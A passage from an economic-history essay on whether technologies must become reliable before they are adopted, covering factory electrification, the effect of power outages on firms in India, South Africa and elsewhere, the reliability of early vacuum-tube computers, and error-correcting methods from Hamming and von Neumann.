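The best-known economic history of this change is *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, by Paul David and Gavin Wright (1999). It builds on Warren Devine's 1983 history of how factories drove their machinery and on an earlier comparison of dynamos with computers by David, who also wrote the study of the reaper. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the driving power in American factories in 1900. David and Wright put the share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

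Productivity in American manufacturing rose sharply during the last part of this change. Economists measure productivity growth as the growth in output that increases in labor and capital don't explain. It had been less than 1 percent a year for about thirty years. Faster growth began in 1919, 37 years after Pearl Street opened. From then until 1929, productivity grew by more than 5 percent a year, and its growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

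David and Wright attribute much of the gain to factory layout. In a factory with a main shaft, the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the walls had to be strong enough to hold up the shafting. With separate motors, owners could build light, single-story factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials then moved faster, with less carrying back and forth.

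Most manufacturers already had a factory, however, and replacing one that still worked was seldom worthwhile. Suppose an old factory, with its buildings and shafts already in place, can make an article for 8. A new electric factory can make it for 6, but the building and machines add 3, for a total of 9. A new manufacturer should build the electric factory, because a new one of the old type would cost 11 per article. The existing owner should keep the old factory. If higher wages then raise the old factory's cost to 11 and the new one's total cost to 10, the existing owner should rebuild.

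War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers earned 50 to 70 percent more per hour, after inflation, than they had ten years before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Money for new plants was also easier to raise in the 1920s, so owners who had only added motors to old factories could now build new ones around unit drive.

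The price of power fell at about the same time. David and Wright write that electrification gained real momentum after 1914–17, when electricity rates dropped substantially relative to other prices. Larger generating plants and longer lines had made current cheaper to produce. State regulation also helped by freeing power companies from town governments and making it easier for them to raise money for regional networks.

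The figures support a link between electricity and the surge. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from each dollar of buildings and machines, and this correlation grew stronger during the decade. The correlation does not prove that electricity caused the whole gain, since a firm that built a new factory could adopt electric motors, assembly lines and better management at the same time. David and Wright argue that the new labor market and the new power system reinforced each other.

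### Britain and Japan

Britain electrified its factories later than the United States, mainly because cheap public power arrived later. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, describe a British electricity industry of many small companies, with a large regional network only in the northeast. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and the board built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones.

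Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent in 1924–37, and it was faster after 1929 than before, which fits the timing of the grid. But the gain was much smaller than the American one, although labor costs had risen about as fast in both countries between 1913 and 1924. Britain had an overvalued currency and was losing export markets. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience coping with high wages and could hire more high-school graduates, who learned new routines quickly.

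Evidence from Japan supports the argument about existing factories. Many small Japanese weaving firms had never owned a steam engine, because a small one cost too much for the work it did. They went straight from hand looms to looms with electric motors. By 1930 Japan had gone further than the United States in changing to electric power.

Japanese studies also show why the owners of an existing factory might hesitate to adopt unit drive. In 1923, unit-drive equipment cost spinning mills 10 to 27 percent more than group-drive equipment. Data from 1938 show that unit drive raised output per spindle but cut power use by only 7 or 8 percent. The cost comparison leaves out the savings on a new building designed without shafts, which an existing mill could get only by rebuilding.

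### A factory's own plant or purchased power

American manufacturers could use electric motors without trusting a power company, because they could generate their own current. Many did, and until about 1914–17 industrial plants had more generating capacity than the public stations. Doubts about the public supply could therefore have delayed the purchase of power without delaying the adoption of motors.

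David and Wright attribute the later move to purchased power to its price and the growth of the large stations. Their account of electrification includes no figures for power cuts or motor breakdowns, and they do not present unreliability as a cause of the delay. They mention reliability mainly as a benefit inside the factory. With unit drive, materials flowed more dependably, and an owner could alter one department without shutting down the rest. Factories gained these benefits by adopting unit drive, so they cannot have been a precondition for adopting it.

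Reliability may still have mattered more than this suggests, because connecting stations to one another made power both cheaper and more dependable. Suppose ten towns each need one generator, and each generator is out of order 5 percent of the time. If each town keeps its own spare, the towns need 20 generators, and any one town is without power 0.25 percent of the time. If lines connect the towns, 14 generators, six fewer, can serve all of them and will fall short only 0.04 percent of the time, provided that the lines hold and the generators fail independently.

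A manufacturer who gave up a private generating plant after the local stations joined a network could have been responding to the lower price, the steadier supply or both. To tell which mattered, historians would need to compare places where power cost the same but failed at different rates, or find what owners wrote when they scrapped their generators, because national figures on price and capacity don't separate the two effects.

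The move to purchased power also changed who could end a stoppage. A factory owner whose own engine broke down could send for a mechanic or start a spare. When the public supply failed, every motor in the factory stopped, and an owner who had scrapped the old generators could only wait for the power company to restore it.

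## What power cuts do to factories today

Many countries now have modern electric factories but an unreliable supply of electricity. Economists can test how much reliability matters there by comparing similar factories whose power fails more or less often. Its effect is harder to isolate in the decades after 1880, when the price of power, the motors and the design of factories all changed along with reliability. Today the motors are mature and engineers everywhere know how to lay out an electric factory.

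*Defying Outages* (Solis 2025) summarizes World Bank surveys of firms in 159 economies. Firms that have outages report 12.5 a month in South Asia, lasting 0.4 hours each, and 7.6 a month in sub-Saharan Africa, lasting 1.9 hours each. These firms therefore have power about 99.3 percent of the time in South Asia and 98 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Both figures are below the rough estimate of 99.6 percent for Edison's first station, though that estimate left out local outages.

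Availability alone doesn't show which supply is worse for a factory. If every interruption is followed by another two hours of cleaning and reheating, a factory in either region loses about 30 hours a month.

### Indian factories and the water behind the dams

*How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?* (Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell, 2016) is the most thorough study of a single country. It uses India's official factory survey from 1992 to 2010, which covers about 225,000 factories, and government estimates of the share of electricity demand that went unmet in each state. In 2005 the average factory was in a state where 7.2 percent of demand went unmet.

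Comparing factories' revenue in years with more and fewer power shortages gives a wrong estimate of the harm shortages do. When a state's economy booms, factories use more power and the state runs short, so shortages tend to come in good years for business. In the Indian data, factories' revenue was slightly higher when shortages were worse.

Allcott and colleagues needed an instrument, which is something that changed the supply of power but affected factories in no other way. They used the water available to hydroelectric dams, which cost so little to run that their output depends mainly on rain and snow in the hills above them. Rain also affects farms and towns, so they controlled for each state's total rainfall. They could still separate rain's effect on hydropower from its other effects because rain often falls outside the areas that feed the dams, some states buy power from dams in other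 states, and some depend on hydropower much more than others.

In years with more water behind the dams, states had more electricity, but demand for it was no higher and harvests were no larger. The price that factories paid did not change detectably, because state power companies cut customers off in dry years instead of charging more. The study therefore separates the effect of reliability from that of price, which the history of American electrification does not do.

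Each extra percentage point of shortage cut the average factory's revenue by 1.1 percent. At the 2005 level of shortage, that is a loss of 7.7 percent. A simulation based on the same factories gave a loss of 5.6 percent, and managers in a World Bank survey estimated it at 7.8 percent.

Productivity, here measured against materials and electricity as well as labor and capital, fell by only 0.3 percent per point of shortage, too little to distinguish from zero. The reason is that a stopped factory doesn't use up its materials. When looms stop, the thread stays on them and workers can weave it later, but the building and machines keep losing value and the workers still need their wages. For a factory without a generator,

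productivity loss ≈ share of time without power × (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share of revenue that goes to inputs the factory can stop using at once. Materials take about 71 percent of revenue and electricity 2 percent, so *m* is about 0.73. A factory that stands idle 10 percent of the time loses about 2.7 percent of its productivity. Its revenue falls by at least 10 percent, because it sells nothing from those hours and may hire fewer workers if it expects more outages. The productivity loss is larger in industries such as plastics, where an outage can spoil the material in the machine.

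### Letting someone else use the power

A factory can also cope with outages by buying the parts that take the most electricity to make. *Electricity shortages and firm productivity* (Fisher-Vanden, Mansur and Wang, 2015) studied 23,000 energy-intensive Chinese firms from 1999 to 2004, a period of severe shortages. It measured scarcity by how hard coal and other thermal power stations were running. As power became scarcer, firms used less energy and more materials, which suggests that they had begun to buy parts they used to make. A machinery maker, for example, might buy finished castings instead of melting metal itself.

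These firms avoided large productivity losses, but their cost per unit of output rose by 8 percent. The method also works only if suppliers have power, so it can't protect a country from a nationwide shortage. In India, Allcott and colleagues found no sign that the average factory used less electricity per rupee of revenue when shortages worsened.

Other firms work shorter hours or change their production schedules. This is easier when the power company announces the cuts in advance, as in South Africa, where they usually follow a timetable of two- to four-hour blocks.

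### Who can afford a generator

Generators are the most direct buffer. In India, power from a factory's own generator cost about 7 rupees per kilowatt-hour in 2005, compared with 4.5 rupees from the grid. That is 56 percent more, but electricity is a small part of most factories' costs and they need the generator only during outages. The extra running cost came to about 0.2 percent of revenue. Buying the generator cost far more, as the simulation shows:

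| Share of profit lost to shortages | Factories with a generator | Factories without |
|---|---|---|
| Lost production and dearer power | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Buying the generator | 7.7% | – |
| Total | 8.0% | 10.0% |

Large factories pay less for each unit of generator capacity, because a generator ten times as powerful costs only about seven times as much, by the study's estimate. Not counting the purchase of generators, shortages cost the average ten-worker factory about 6 percent of its profit and the average 100-worker factory about 2 percent. Solis puts the price of even a small diesel generator at roughly $10,000, which is often too much for a small firm that can't borrow. In the World Bank surveys, firms with at least 100 workers were about 18 percentage points more likely to have a generator than firms with fewer than 20, after allowing for outages, type of business and country.

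The simulation probably overstates how much generators help, because it assumes each one can run the whole factory. *When the Lights Go Out* (Lashitew, 2026), a study of 63,200 manufacturers in 121 developing countries, found that those with their own power still lost revenue during outages. In Nigeria, 70.7 percent of firms own or share a generator (African Development Bank figures, reported by Addeh, 2026, in *AfDB*), but outages still cost firms about 3 percent of their annual sales (Tunji, 2026, *Power outages cost Nigerian firms 3% of annual sales*).

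Lost sales also don't include what firms spend to keep working. In Benin, generators, voltage stabilizers and other backup equipment make up nearly half of what businesses spend on electricity, according to *New CATF analysis reveals hidden electricity costs are stalling growth* (2025) by the Clean Air Task Force, an advocacy group.

Some firms have given up on the public supply and generate all their own power, as many American manufacturers did before the First World War. More than 250 large Nigerian firms left the grid in 2024, according to *From death spiral to economic engine*, the Energy for Growth Hub's comparison of five African countries.

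The harm from an unreliable grid depends heavily on which factories lose power. Allcott and colleagues simulated a scheme that let Indian factories choose cheaper electricity in return for more outages. Only 8 percent of factories had to accept, because they were large and together used half of industry's grid power. The average loss of profit, before counting the cost of generators, fell from 5.6 to 0.4 percent, although the total shortage stayed the same.

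### Jobs and investment in South Africa

South Africa had one of the most reliable grids in Africa until its power stations could no longer meet demand. Since 2007 its power company, Eskom, has often had to cut power to neighborhoods in turn, a practice South Africans call load shedding. *Jobs, investments, and exporting* (Ndubuisi and Avenyo, 2026) used tax records to follow manufacturers in 41 industries through the crisis, and compared industries that depend heavily on the energy sector with those that depend on it less.

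When the power crisis worsened by one standard deviation, a typical swing in its severity, employment fell by 0.08 percent in household appliances, the industry least dependent on electricity. It fell by up to 3.2 percent in the most dependent industry, which makes coke, petroleum products and nuclear fuel. Investment fell by 0.02 percent in the first industry and by up to 0.8 percent in the second. In dependent industries, the crisis hurt domestic firms, older firms and firms short of money. Younger firms showed no measurable harm, perhaps because their founders had planned for outages from the start.

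This comparison isolates the effect of power cuts less well than the Indian one because South African electricity prices also rose. The Energy for Growth Hub reports a nearly tenfold increase since 2007. Higher prices would hurt the same industries most, so they may explain some of the lost jobs.

Estimates for other African countries vary widely. Solis cites a 2018 study that implies firms in 14 sub-Saharan countries would sell 85 percent more if their outages fell to South Africa's level at the time. But firms in the region that have outages lose power for only about 2 percent of the month on average. Lost running time can't explain such a large gain, so either outages do much more lasting damage or the estimate reflects other problems in the places with the worst power supply.

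### A threshold or a steady cost?

In the Indian simulation, factories do not suddenly become unprofitable at any level of shortage. If they have only their existing generators, their losses rise almost in a straight line, to 18 percent of profit when the power is off 20 percent of the time. If they can buy more generators, the loss from lost production and more expensive power peaks at 1.7 percent of profit, at a shortage of only 3 percent, then levels off because so many factories buy generators. At a shortage of 20 percent, the generators cost another 4.2 percent of profit.

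Total losses change gradually because a generator starts to pay at a different level of shortage for each owner.

South African evidence better suggests a threshold, with employment falling only when power cuts are severe. Bhorat and Köhler (2024), in *Watts happening to work?*, combined labor surveys from 2008 to 2023 with Eskom's records. Light load shedding was not associated with any fall in employment or working hours, but heavy load shedding was, and the association grew stronger as the cuts got worse. Manufacturing accounted for most of the link with employment. The threshold may exist because a battery or a rearranged shift can cover one short cut in a day but not three.

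These are associations, and other conditions during periods of heavy load shedding may also have hurt jobs. Even if the outages did cause the job losses, the pattern shows a level below which outages do little harm, not a level of reliability that industry needs to exist. South African factories lost jobs in the worst years, but most kept operating.

### Factories that never opened

All these estimates could miss the largest effect of unreliable power, because they come mainly from firms that already exist. Suppose 100 people would open similar factories if the power were reliable, but outages deter 30 of them and the other 70 lose 5 percent of their output. A survey of the working factories would find a loss of 5 percent, but the region would have lost about a third of its potential output.

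Kassem (2018) points out that studies of shortages measure how firms that already have electricity react when it becomes scarcer, not what happens when electricity first arrives. The Indian results based on the dams have the same limit, because a single dry year rarely decides whether somebody builds a factory.

Allcott and colleagues compared about 100,000 new factories to look for longer-term effects. When shortages around the time of opening were 10 percentage points worse, new factories were in industries that used about 3 percent less electricity per unit of revenue. The factories also had about 7 percent less capital, such as buildings and machinery, per unit of revenue, though this result is statistically weaker. Poor supply may therefore have led investors to choose less mechanized work. The effects are modest, and something else could have caused them, because the economists had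 no instrumental variable to isolate the effect of long-run shortages.

The Indian survey also leaves out the businesses most likely to have kept working by hand. Workshops with fewer than ten workers, or fewer than 20 if they have no electricity, don't have to register as factories. Unregistered workshops employ around 80 percent of India's manufacturing workers but produce only about a third of manufacturing output. No one can tell from these figures how many would have mechanized with better power, since small workshops also lack money, space and customers.

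Fried and Lagakos (2020), in *Electricity and Firm Productivity*, built a model of the whole economy to study the long-run effects of outages. The model in a later version of the paper predicts that outages do little harm at first, but over time keep existing firms smaller and discourage new ones from opening. Small measured effects could therefore be compatible with large eventual ones, although the large effects come from the model and not from a count of missing factories.

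Morocco provides some indirect evidence that reliable power helps attract manufacturers. The share of firms there with outages fell from 35 percent in 2013 to 11 percent in 2023, and the country now ships more than 500,000 vehicles a year to the European Union. But Morocco is also close to its European customers, so we can't tell how many carmakers would have stayed away if the power had remained unreliable.

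### When the machine runs but the output is wrong

A power cut is easier to deal with than most failures, because everyone notices it at once and a generator can supply the missing electricity. A machine that keeps running but gives wrong output is harder to guard against, because somebody has to find the errors first.

Protecting against failures can cost much more when they are hard to spot. At the 2005 level of shortage, an Indian factory with a generator paid 56 percent extra for power about 7 percent of the time, which raised its average cost of power by about 4 percent. If nobody knows which jobs have gone wrong, a checker has to look at all of them, so a check that adds 56 percent to the cost of each job raises the average cost by 56 percent.

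Mistakes also waste materials. A loom that weaves faulty cloth uses up thread that a stopped loom would leave for the next day. If a tenth of the cloth is worthless, the factory loses about 10 percent of its productivity, compared with 2.7 percent if the looms stand idle for a tenth of the time. Studies of power cuts therefore probably understate the harm from a machine that makes mistakes as often as the power fails.

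Bad voltage is the closest parallel on the electric grid, because the current keeps flowing but can damage the equipment using it. Berkouwer (2021) argues in *What's reliability without voltage quality?* that voltage fluctuations are often more disruptive than outages. In a survey of businesses in Ghana for the Energy for Growth Hub, 26 percent of respondents said fluctuations had burned out at least one appliance in the past year. A voltage stabilizer can protect a firm's machines automatically because the correct voltage is known in advance, whereas few other products can be checked so simply.

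## Computers built from vacuum tubes, 1945–1960

The first electronic computers could stop without warning or keep running and print a wrong number. They used vacuum tubes as switches. A vacuum tube is a sealed bulb in which a heated metal part gives off electrons, and like a light bulb it eventually burns out. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Proof that large vacuum-tube devices would work*, nobody before the computer ENIAC tried to build a device that depended on hundreds of tubes, because one of them would soon fail.

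Early computing provides some of the best support for the claim that reliability had to come before adoption, at least for business and military users, who needed much more reliable machines than scientists did.

### ENIAC

The University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC for the US Army between 1943 and 1945 to calculate the paths of shells. It had almost 18,000 tubes. If each tube has a 99.99 percent chance of lasting the day, the chance that all 18,000 last is 17 percent.

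J. Presper Eckert, who led the electronic design, used only tubes that had already survived some hours of running, because tubes tend to fail either early or late in their lives. He ran them at about a quarter of their normal voltage, which kept them cooler, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *J. Presper Eckert*. He also divided the machine into units that the staff could replace quickly.

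At first, several of ENIAC's tubes burned out almost every day, and the machine was out of action about half the time. Most of the tubes failed while they were warming up or cooling down, so the engineers stopped switching the machine off. Failures then fell to about one every two days. At that rate, the average tube would have lasted almost a century. The Computer History Museum's *ENIAC tube change* reports that the maintenance team eventually learned to fix a failed tube in 15 minutes.

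If these had been the only stoppages, ENIAC would have been available 99.5 percent of the time. But in December 1947, a few months after the Army had restarted it at a laboratory in Maryland, it did only two hours of productive work a week. *Working on ENIAC* (Haigh and Priestley, 2016) reports that the staff spent 49 percent of the time checking and repairing the hardware, and 17 percent setting up problems and testing the settings.

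Burned-out tubes were easier to deal with than intermittent faults. Homer Spence, a technician, found so many bad solder joints that he resoldered every joint in the machine. Frank Grubbs, a mathematical analyst, used three weeks of computer time before he got any useful results. Unreliable power supplies and intermittent faults took up some of this time, but so did a mistake in the mathematics, upgrades to the machine, and preparations for a visit by the Secretary of the Army.

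ENIAC's longest run without a failure was 116 hours, in 1954. If its only failures had been burned-out tubes, one every two days on average, a year of continuous operation would probably have included a failure-free run twice as long.

Setting up a new problem on ENIAC also took many days, according to the Computer History Museum, because the operators had to connect cables and set switches all over the machine. In the spring of 1948 a new system let them enter a program as a list of two-digit codes instead. *Engineering “The Miracle of the ENIAC”* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) uses the operators' log to follow the change. The first big job, a simulation of nuclear chain reactions, began on April 17 and ran into trouble immediately. On April 28 the physicist Nick Metropolis slowed ENIAC's clock from 100,000 to 60,000 pulses a second. The machine became reliable almost at once, and the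 job was finished by May 10.

The Army could give up 40 percent of ENIAC's speed. ENIAC took 30 seconds to work out a shell's path that took 12 hours on a hand calculator, according to Tom's Hardware's *ENIAC, the world's first general-purpose digital computer, turns 80 years old today* (2026). In two productive hours a week, it could do 240 of these calculations, enough to fill a 40-hour week for 72 people working by hand. If the machine broke down, the scientists could usually wait a day and run the problem again. ENIAC therefore needed very little reliability to be useful for this work, and its users did not wait for a better machine.

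### The Lyons payroll

J. Lyons and Company, which ran bakeries and teashops in Britain, wanted a computer for office work such as payroll, which has to be ready on time. Nobody was selling a suitable one, so the company built its own, based on EDSAC, a scientific computer at Cambridge University. It called the machine LEO, for Lyons Electronic Office.

The payroll program for the LEO I computer had to process the records of 18,000 employees within 16 hours, according to Our Computer Heritage's *Systems architectures for the LEO I computer* (2011). The finished program took 1.5 seconds per employee, compared with eight minutes for an experienced clerk, according to Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024). The program would therefore have needed 7.5 hours for all 18,000, leaving more than eight hours for repairs and repeated work.

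In January 1952 Lyons tested LEO by running it for 59 hours, calculating tax tables. A photograph in the Centre for Computing History's *54266 LEO I Reliability Test* shows the results on a blackboard after 36 hours. LEO had broken down five times, for 83 minutes in all, and halted another 14 times, for 60 minutes. It had been stopped for less than 7 percent of the time, but the breakdowns had also wasted two and a half hours of work.

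With one breakdown every seven hours, a 7.5-hour payroll run would have had only about a one in three chance of finishing without interruption. The programmers added restart points so that the operators had to repeat only part of a run after a fault. The programs also checked their own totals, and one contained alternative code for use when a particularly troublesome circuit was misbehaving (Aris 2000, *Inventing Systems Engineering*).

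LEO's chief engineer judged that the machine was still not reliable enough for regular and intensive clerical work (Pinkerton 1954, *Operating and Engineering Experience Gained with LEO*). He wrote the paper for a symposium in March 1953.

Lyons began trial runs of the payroll that June. It then ran the computer in parallel with the old system, compared the results and found the cause of every difference. Some of the mistakes were in the old system. Lyons did not rely on the computer's results until February 1954.

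The delay was partly due to the input equipment rather than the computer itself. Lyons had wanted to feed in the data from magnetic tape, but the tape did not start and stop properly, and the equipment depended on a new type of tube that often failed. The company switched to paper tape and punched cards, but these were not ready until 1953, so even a perfectly reliable processor could not have run the full payroll in 1952. Caminer, who led the programming and was preparing the payroll throughout, estimates in *Behind the Curtain at LEO* (2003) that the mistake of choosing magnetic tape delayed the work by two years.

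Lyons had intended to have a backup machine before it used LEO for live work. It went ahead without one, but limited the payroll to 10,000 people and planned for emergency payments. A second computer was expensive. The next model, LEO II, cost £90,000 in 1958, according to the Computer History Museum's *LEO II main console display tube*.

The backup did not arrive until May 1957. By then the original LEO was also handling daily orders for about 200 teashops and a Ford Motor Company payroll that had reached 10,000 people. Caminer later considered running these jobs without a backup potentially as great a blunder as the choice of magnetic tape. But the payroll was never late, and Lyons never used the emergency plans.

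Lyons therefore waited for better reliability before it trusted the computer with wages. In practice, its threshold was less strict than the stated one, because managers gave the machine more urgent work once it had performed well for a few months.

### Whirlwind and SAGE

Air defense was even more demanding, since an attack could come at any hour. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a computer called Whirlwind, which the military used in the early 1950s to test a system for tracking aircraft by radar. In *Analysis of Recent Performance Records for the Whirlwind Computer System*, Rich (1955) counted every failure over 20 weeks that interrupted the system or would have interrupted it if all of it had been in use. There were 244 failures, an average of one every 10.6 hours of running, and each took about 23 minutes to fix. Whirlwind was usable for 96.5 percent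 of its operating time.

One reason was marginal checking, in which maintenance staff ran test programs while they lowered or raised the voltage in part of the machine. The change caused errors in weak tubes but not in healthy ones, so the staff could replace the weak tubes before they failed in normal use. Preventive maintenance of all kinds took about an hour and a quarter a day.

During the 20 weeks, the staff replaced 437 failed tubes and found 92 percent of them during scheduled maintenance. The other 35 are included in the 244 failures. If all 437 had failed while the system was in use, it would have stopped about every four hours instead of every 10.6.

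Marginal checking did not find every fault. Design weaknesses caused only 16 of the failures but 21 percent of the lost time, partly because the checks in the affected sections were inadequate and engineers had to trace the signals to find the faults.

A new kind of memory also made Whirlwind more dependable. In August 1953 its engineers began to replace its electrostatic memory, which stored data as spots of charge inside special tubes, with magnetic cores, tiny rings that each stored a 1 or a 0 depending on which way the ring was magnetized. W. N. Papian of MIT described the first results in the *Proceedings of the Eastern Joint Computer Conference* (1954). Each stored number carried an extra digit that recorded whether it contained an odd or even number of 1s, and an alarm rang if the two no longer matched when the computer read the number back.

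The alarm went off three or four times a week at first. By late November it had been silent for four weeks, during which the computer had used the memory about 100 billion times. Two wrong digits in the same number could cancel out and escape this check, but the improvement was still large. Electrostatic memory gave much more trouble in the IBM 701 at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Willard Bouricius, who reported on that computer at the same conference, blamed the memory for roughly half of the machine's errors and maintenance time.

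The US Air Force based SAGE, a network of air-defense centers that began operating in 1958, on Whirlwind's design. IBM built the computers, and each main center had two, so that one could take over if the other failed. If each machine had been only as dependable as Whirlwind, it would have been down for about 300 hours a year. Both would have been down at the same time for about 11 hours a year, or 0.12 percent of the time, if their failures had been independent.

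The two computers were unlikely to fail completely independently, because they shared a building and ran the same programs. But a second computer could reduce downtime far more than any likely improvement in tubes. The Air Force had the money to install one at the start, whereas Lyons ran its payroll for more than three years without one.

### Acceptance tests and daily use

American buyers also tested computers before they accepted them. UNIVAC, the first electronic computer sold for general business use in the United States, went to its first customer in 1951. The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, devised tests for the early machines. S. N. Alexander and R. D. Elbourn described these tests at the 1953 conference.

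The test runs usually lasted between 15 and 25 minutes. A defect was minor if the operator could clear it from the controls, and major if somebody had to inspect or adjust the inside of the machine. Five UNIVACs completed 62 runs of the general test with no major defects and ten minor ones. The magnetic tape drives did worse, with four major and 35 minor defects in 147 runs, and were down for 17 percent of the time.

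The makers submitted one of the five machines for the tape test in November 1951, but it did not pass until February 1952, after they had made many improvements to the tape drives. This is strong evidence that reliability had to come before adoption, because a customer refused to take a computer until its makers had made it more reliable.

A computer that passed the test could still be unreliable in daily use. Alexander and Elbourn pointed out that the makers' specialists looked after each machine during the test, and that a few hours of running could not show how often serious breakdowns would occur. They thought a customer who needed assurance of reliability should rent a computer with a performance guarantee.

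The delayed UNIVAC went to the Pentagon, where it was usable only 61 percent of the time over the next 18 months. Robert Kopp, an Air Force engineer, reported that preventive maintenance took 20 percent of the time and breakdowns 19 percent. The staff replaced about 2,100 tubes. The cooling system supplied just over half the intended airflow, and two power transformers burned out.

Kopp's team also found that the tubes depended heavily on staying hot. They kept the computer on continuously until September 1953, when a staff shortage forced them to switch it off for a weekend. Over the following week, it did only eight hours of good work. They had to remove scores of weak tubes, and it took about six weeks for the machine to start up on a Monday without trouble.

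UNIVAC was better at avoiding wrong answers. Much of its circuitry was duplicated, and the machine stopped when the two copies disagreed. Its Air Force users knew of no mistake it had introduced into a calculation. The duplicate circuits added parts that could fail, but they exposed errors that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The logs allow a rough comparison of availability. The IBM 701's available time in the table includes time lost to operators' mistakes, because the computer itself was working.

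| Computer | Period | Available, counting all maintenance as downtime | Available outside scheduled maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force UNIVAC | June 1952–December 1953 | 61% | 76% |
| Los Alamos IBM 701 | August–October 1953 | 84% | About 95% |
| Whirlwind | September 1954–February 1955 | About 90% | 96.5% |

These were different machines with different staff, so the table does not prove that tube computers in general improved so quickly. Kopp had only 11 people to keep UNIVAC running around the clock and thought that more maintenance would have raised its availability. IBM's own engineers maintained the 701. But maintenance methods were spreading. Kopp's team was preparing to introduce marginal checking, and the April issue of the trade magazine Computers and Automation (1955) carried an article on the method and pictures of General Electric's tests on tubes made for computers.

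At Los Alamos, programming errors took up more of the computer's time than hardware faults did. Bouricius said that users spent about half of the good computing time finding mistakes in their programs. That was roughly 40 percent of total machine time from August to October, compared with 16 percent for maintenance and machine errors combined. In January 1952 nobody at the laboratory knew how to program a 701. By December 1953 about 75 people were doing so, and the laboratory had a second machine on order.

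### Why firms bought computers

Reliability probably affected which jobs firms gave to computers more than how many firms bought them. Customers did care about it. Howard Engstrom, who organized the technical program of the 1953 conference, said that the organizers made reliability part of its theme because people who wanted to use computers had repeatedly asked how dependable the machines were. But the fastest growth came from a smaller, cheaper machine that fitted easily into offices already using punched cards.

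In 1954, the year that Lyons began to rely on LEO, General Electric began using a UNIVAC for the payroll of its appliance factories in Louisville, Kentucky. Few firms could afford a computer of that size, and only 46 of the original UNIVACs were built. IBM began delivering its model 650 at the end of the same year and eventually made nearly 2,000. The 650 rented for a few thousand dollars a month, compared with well over $10,000 for a 701. It stored its data on a spinning magnetic drum, which was slow but cheap, and it could read the punched cards that IBM's customers already had.

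Punched-card machines, which sorted cards and added up the numbers on them, remained far more common than computers throughout the 1950s. Haigh and Priestley count 45,000 punched-card installations in the United States in 1959, more than 20 times the number of 650 computers that IBM ever made. IBM took in more revenue from punched-card products than from computers until 1962.

The 650 also had far fewer tubes than a UNIVAC, so it had fewer parts to fail and was cheaper. Its sales figures therefore can't show how much customers valued reliability and how much they valued the lower price. Renting spread the cost over many months and made IBM responsible for repairs, so a customer did not need engineers like Kopp's team, who took about eight months to train.

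High wages gave American firms another reason to buy computers. Aris argues that clerks in the United States were so expensive that even a modest saving in staff could justify a computer, and that most early business systems there did much the same work as the punched-card machines before them. High wages also meant that firms could accept less reliable computers. British clerks were paid less, so a computer had to do more to justify its price.

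Fashion also influenced companies' decisions to buy computers. Caminer and Pinkerton toured American computer installations in 1958 and were startled by how many large machines they saw. In many cases they could not work out how the owner had justified the expense. Managers seemed to assume that every big company needed a computer.

LEO's later history suggests that reliability alone was not enough to win customers. Lyons had shown by the mid-1950s that its computer could pay thousands of people on time, and it then built faster models for other firms. But it had a small home market and no existing office-machine customers, while IBM could sell computers to firms that already rented its punched-card equipment. Lyons merged its computer business with English Electric's in 1963 and sold its share the next year. Deliveries of the last model, LEO III, ended in 1969 after 61 machines.

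## Dependable computing from undependable parts, 1950–2000

A computer can be more reliable than its parts, as long as something catches their failures in time. The US Air Force relied on this when it installed SAGE's computers in pairs in the late 1950s. By then mathematicians had published other methods, and engineers developed more over the next three decades. With these methods, the reliability threshold applies to the whole system, including its spares, checks and retries. A user who needs 99 percent reliability has no reason to care how often a single part fails if the whole system meets that figure. The protection adds to the running cost, as maintenance does.

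### Hamming's code

Richard Hamming was a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, he left a long calculation running one Friday in 1947 and found on Monday that an early error had ruined it. The machine could detect an error, and Hamming wondered why it couldn't also find the wrong digit and correct it.

*Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) describes failures in two computers that Bell Laboratories built for the Army. The computers contained 8,900 relays, or electrically operated switches, and two or three failed every day. Checking circuits caught the errors, but calculations often halted at night and on weekends, when the computers ran unattended.

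Hamming's solution was to add several check digits to each number, each covering a different group of positions. In his seven-digit code, positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold the checks. The computer sets each check digit so that its group contains an even number of 1s:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

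The number 12 is 1100 in binary, and the code turns it into 0111100. Suppose a faulty relay changes the fifth digit, so that the computer reads 0111000. Groups 1 and 4 now each contain an odd number of 1s, while group 2 still contains an even number. Adding the numbers of the two groups that failed the check gives 1 + 4 = 5, so the computer changes the fifth digit back and continues.

If each digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, four unprotected digits contain an error about 0.4 percent of the time. The seven-digit code fails only when at least two digits are wrong, which happens about 0.002 percent of the time. The code therefore cuts the error rate by a factor of about 190 with the same relays. Three check digits for four data digits is a large overhead, but longer numbers need proportionally fewer, and seven are enough for 64 data digits.

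Hamming expected people to use error-correcting codes first in extreme conditions, such as long unattended runs and large systems that a single failure could shut down. People working in those conditions had the most to lose from a failure.

### Von Neumann and the unreliable checker

Hamming's code helps only if the circuits that apply it work. John von Neumann (1952) considered computers in which every part can fail, including the parts that check for errors, in his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956.

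Von Neumann's basic method was to give the same job to three identical machines and accept the answer that at least two of them gave. If each machine is wrong with probability *η*, and the device that takes the vote malfunctions with probability *ε*, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

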